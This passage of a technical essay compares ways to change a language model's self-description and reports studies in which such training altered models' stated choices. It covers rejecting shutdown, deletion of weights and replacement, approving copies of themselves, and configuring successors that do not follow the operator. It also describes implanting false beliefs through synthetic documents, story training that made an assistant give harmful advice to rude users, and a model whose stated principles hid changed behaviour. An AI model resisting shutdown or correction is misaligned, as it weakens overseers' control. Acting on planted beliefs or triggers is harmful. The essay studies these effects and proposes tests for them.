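where $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer and $c$ is everything before it, including the question and the chat template's markers. If the answer is "I was made by Castell", the loss rewards "Castell" after those words. If the answer is just "Castell", it rewards that name straight after the assistant tag. This covers the one-word reply that an edit at "I" would probably miss.

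Nobody has to decide which token represents the model, because the error signal travels back through attention to all the earlier positions that affected the answer. For a weight matrix $W$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_i g_i x_i^{T}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector entering the matrix at position $i$, and $g_i$ measures how the loss changes with the matrix's output there. Each term is a column times a row, the same form as ROME's update. But ROME's update is a single term built from one chosen key vector, while this sum has a term for every position, including those in the question and the assistant tag. LoRA restricts the change to a low rank, but the change is still computed from the same sum.

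Training also avoids key collision, because it can use the differing vectors at "called" and "by" as well as the shared one at "I". The training examples use the same template as real conversations, so the keys in training should be close to the keys in use.

The loss does not confine the change to the assistant, however. If the vectors at the user's "I" or a fictional robot's "I" resemble the assistant's, part of the change will apply to them too. The general dialogues limit this only to the extent that they contain such cases. A developer could add stories in which other characters name their makers, and questions about who made other assistants, keeping the correct answers unchanged. This is an inference from the loss, and neither ModelScope guide reports a test of it.

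### Five answers to what "I" refers to

A name is a fairly harmless thing to change. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what a model says "I" refers to, then tested whether its decisions changed as well. They wrote five self-descriptions, each with a rule for when the model ends:

| Variant | What "I" refers to | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact trained parameters | When no copy of them exists |
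| Instance | One running process and its context | When the process stops, even if the context survives |
| Family | The whole line of related models, including successors | When the line has no members left |
| Goal | The objective, whatever it is | When no system pursues it |
| Preference | The stable preferences, whatever they are | When nothing has them |

Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions and had a language model paraphrase each 11 times, which gave 1,200 dialogues per variant. The answers were purely declarative, and another model checked that no question-answer pair stated or implied a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim about consciousness. They then used LoRA to train five open-weight models, of about 30 billion to several hundred billion parameters, for 150 steps per variant.

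In the main test, a message described a change that would end one thing and leave the rest alone, such as replacing the model's parameters and deleting every copy of the old ones. It asked the model to approve or decline the change and said that either option met the team's requirements. Each model answered each case 64 times.

Hao and Ho report that the variants rejected the change that would end what their "I" referred to 8 to 52 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. In a second test, the models chose three components to carry over to a new deployment, and Hao and Ho scored both the first choice and the top three. Across the three measures, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction.

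The per-model tables in their appendix don't fit this description of the baseline. The last three columns here are averages of those tables, in per cent:

| Variant | Published gain in points | Untrained models reject | Other four variants reject | This variant rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 | 53.4 | 24.5 | 71.4 |
| Instance | 52 | 29.2 | 7.0 | 61.6 |
| Family | 27 | 38.8 | 58.2 | 81.8 |
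| Goal | 8 | 68.8 | 61.6 | 69.2 |
| Preference | 24 | 96.8 | 67.4 | 91.0 |

The published gains are close to the gap between each variant and the other four, but in most rows they differ greatly from the gap between the variant and the untrained models. Measured against the untrained models, rejection rose by 18 points for weights, 32 for instance and 43 for family, barely changed for goal, and fell by 6 points for preference. Rejection rose in 15 of the 25 comparisons behind these averages, stayed the same in 3 and fell in 7.

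The main finding holds in a narrower form. Each variant rejects changes to its own referent more often than the other variants do, which is hard to explain except by the content of the training. But training on a self-description also seems to have made the models more likely to accept most of these changes, which partly or wholly cancelled the effect specific to each referent. The untrained models already rejected a change of preferences 96.8% of the time, so that rate could hardly rise. The baseline for gpt-oss-120b is also unreliable, because the model reached a decision in only 9 of 64 answers about its parameters.

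#### Identical copies

The same weights can run on many machines, so four of the five descriptions allow a model to exist in several places at once. Hao and Ho told the models about another deployment with the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was the same individual. In two further tests, the model could approve a plan to shut itself down and hand its work to another system, or a plan to create a redundant copy of itself. These are the average rates, in per cent:

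| Variant | Says the copy is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preference | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

The second column is the least surprising, because the training dialogues include explicit criteria for when something counts as the same individual. The replacement results go further beyond the training data. The weights variant usually refused to let its parameters disappear, but usually accepted its own shutdown if an identical copy would continue. The instance variant, which would cease to exist when its process ended in either case, refused both replacements.

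Training made four of the five models more likely to approve a copy of themselves and made Gemma less likely to, a difference the average for copying doesn't show. In those four models, the untrained version approved a copy at most 3% of the time, while the four variants that can exist in several places did so between 12% and 97% of the time. In Gemma, the rate fell from 69% to 12% or less.

In another scenario, the model configured its own successor. In 96% of cases, the untrained models chose a successor that follows the operator. The family, goal and preference variants did so in 41% to 46% of cases, and about as often trained the successor to see itself as their continuation. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario leaves the configuration to the model and contains no instruction about it.

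The models chose between options in hypothetical situations, and each was trained with a single random seed. None had tools or could act on its choice. The results show that training on 1,200 dialogues about what "I" means can alter models' stated decisions about shutdown, replacement and copying, even though the dialogues contain no recommendations.

#### Claims of consciousness

According to Hao and Ho's summary, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim to be conscious, and a range of models then showed related preferences about shutdown, deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Chua and colleagues call this the "consciousness cluster". Their training changed what the model says about itself, while Hao and Ho changed what the word "I" refers to. Neither result depends on whether what the model says about itself is true.

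These preferences seem to follow from the self-description the model learned, so a subject edit at "I" that really changed that description might produce similar preferences. No one appears to have checked this.

### Can third-person documents change first-person answers?

Synthetic-document fine-tuning uses ordinary text instead of dialogues. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat some claim as true, and the developer trains the target model on them. Castell could produce articles about its assistant Veldra without using the word "I". *Social Priors* (2026) lists three established uses of the method: implanting facts about the world, beliefs about the model's own situation (such as how its training works), and beliefs about how AI systems behave.

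Articles about Veldra can change the model's answer to "Who made you?" only if the model connects Veldra with itself. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call this self-locating knowledge. Perry lacked it in the supermarket when he didn't realize that he was the shopper spilling sugar.

"Taken out of context" describes an experiment that trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The model was then prompted for Pangolin's reply to a question, with no mention of German. When training only repeated the original descriptions, accuracy was about 0%. Adding up to 300 paraphrases of each description raised it well above the 2% scored by a model that hadn't been trained on them. However, the prompt named the chatbot or its company, so the model did not have to work out that it was Pangolin. GPT-3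 is also very old now.

Later studies relied on a role instead of a name. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a safe and an unsafe action. With ordinary training text, the model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. When documents showing AIs acting safely made up about 1% of the text, this rate fell to 9%. On questions with no corresponding documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

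The difference persisted after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the two models chose the unsafe action in 9% and 34% of cases. So documents about other AIs can change how a model acts as "an AI assistant", even when no shared name connects the documents to the model.

Training on stories about characters who aren't AIs can also change an assistant's behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

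In other experiments from the same study, the assistant adopted habits more often from characters who resembled it, such as helpful people, than from dismissive ones. The main experiments presented each story as the assistant's own reply to a request, which may have strengthened the effect.

Third-person text about a role the assistant has, or about a character like it, can therefore change how the assistant behaves. None of these experiments tested whether documents about a named product change the developer a model gives after "I was made by". Articles about Veldra would presumably work best when a system prompt supplies the name or the model already gives it reliably. Otherwise, a developer could combine the articles with a few hundred dialogues containing "I am Veldra".

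#### When the statement and the behaviour separate

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the behavioural effects of training on documents can be easy to undo. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

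In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. In a related experiment that used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then took the more profitable option. A developer who only asked these models about their principles would have missed the change.

### Comparing the methods

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared AlphaEdit, prompting and training on synthetic documents as ways to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model used each fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it held to the fact when another model argued against it.

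AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Prompting worked well in related tasks, but the model often stopped asserting the claim when challenged. Training on documents worked well both in related tasks and when the model was challenged, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because each "fact" was a description several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. Sentences about one topic may share a subject, so key collision could account for some of the failure. But an assistant's self-description also consists of several connected statements, so the same difficulty could arise when editing it.

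Document training has side effects too. Without precautions, the model brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by putting a marker before each synthetic document and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

| | Subject edit | Dialogue training | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Exact at its own key, but an edit at "I" may reach other speakers | No fixed address, so the training mix has to protect other speakers | As for dialogues, and the assistant may also adopt traits of the characters described |
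| Reach across phrasings | Weak when the subject is absent or reworded | Probably good if the dialogues are varied | Good for plausible facts about the world, untested for "I was made by" |
| Known side effects | Damage to other facts that share the key | Changed decisions about shutdown and copying | Mentions of the fact in unrelated answers |
| Cost | At most 20 search steps per edit with ROME, plus a sample of keys | 1,200 to 1,500 dialogues, about ten minutes for a small model | Often 10,000 documents or more per fact |

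The last figure comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which used 10,000 documents per fact for its standard version. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000, plus an equal number of web pages. The 2026 paper also describes a version that uses only 200 to 500 documents per fact, which puts the fact in the system prompt and trains the model to believe facts stated there. The resulting beliefs were weaker when a user pushed back over several messages.

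No published work seems to compare subject edits with dialogue training for changing the same model's name. On the available evidence, dialogue training is the better choice for "I was made by Castell", since it requires few resources and doesn't rely on the pronoun "I" to locate the fact being changed. It may leave "Veldra was made by Orrin Labs" unchanged, because the dialogues train a reply rather than a fact about a product. A subject edit at "Veldra" could change that sentence.

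### What to test after changing a self-description

The usual specificity test, which checks neighbours such as other Seattle buildings, is not enough here. All the variants that Hao and Ho trained would probably pass it, because their training had nothing to do with buildings. The test would not detect that one variant now generates objections to the deletion of its weights and another to the end of its process.

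The first tests should vary the wording and the speaker. Besides the prompts in the Veldra grid, they should include the same sentences spoken by the user, a fictional character and another company's assistant. Changing the model's name should also leave its stated developer, limits and abilities the same unless those were meant to change.

The next tests should cover decisions that the new description doesn't mention, such as whether the model accepts shutdown, retraining, monitoring or replacement, and how it would configure a successor. A short version of these tests is worth running even if only the model's name has changed, though there is no evidence yet that a name alone affects such decisions.

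These tests need two baselines, because training can change a model's decisions whatever the new description says. One is the original model. The other is a control, a copy trained in the same way on a different self-description. If $p$ is the rate of some decision, the total change splits into two parts:

$$p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{original}}=(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{control}})+(p_{\text{control}}-p_{\text{original}})$$

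The first bracket is the effect of the new description's content, and the second is the effect of training on any description. With the other four variants in Hao and Ho's experiment as the control, the preference variant's content raised the rejection rate by 23.6 points, while training in general lowered it by 29.4. Comparing this variant only with the original model shows a net drop of 5.8 points and hides both effects. Refusals need to be counted separately because a model that declines to answer has neither accepted nor rejected the change.

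Asking the model whether its behaviour has changed is a poor substitute for these tests. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes from nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general. Asking in the first person made the answers more favourable but no more specific to the model. Fine-tuning on records of a model's behaviour improved its self-descriptions in narrow ways, but it also changed the behaviour they were supposed to describe.

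The tests should also be repeated after any later fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues reversed a model's choices with only 164 conflicting examples, and the model's answers about its principles did not show the change.
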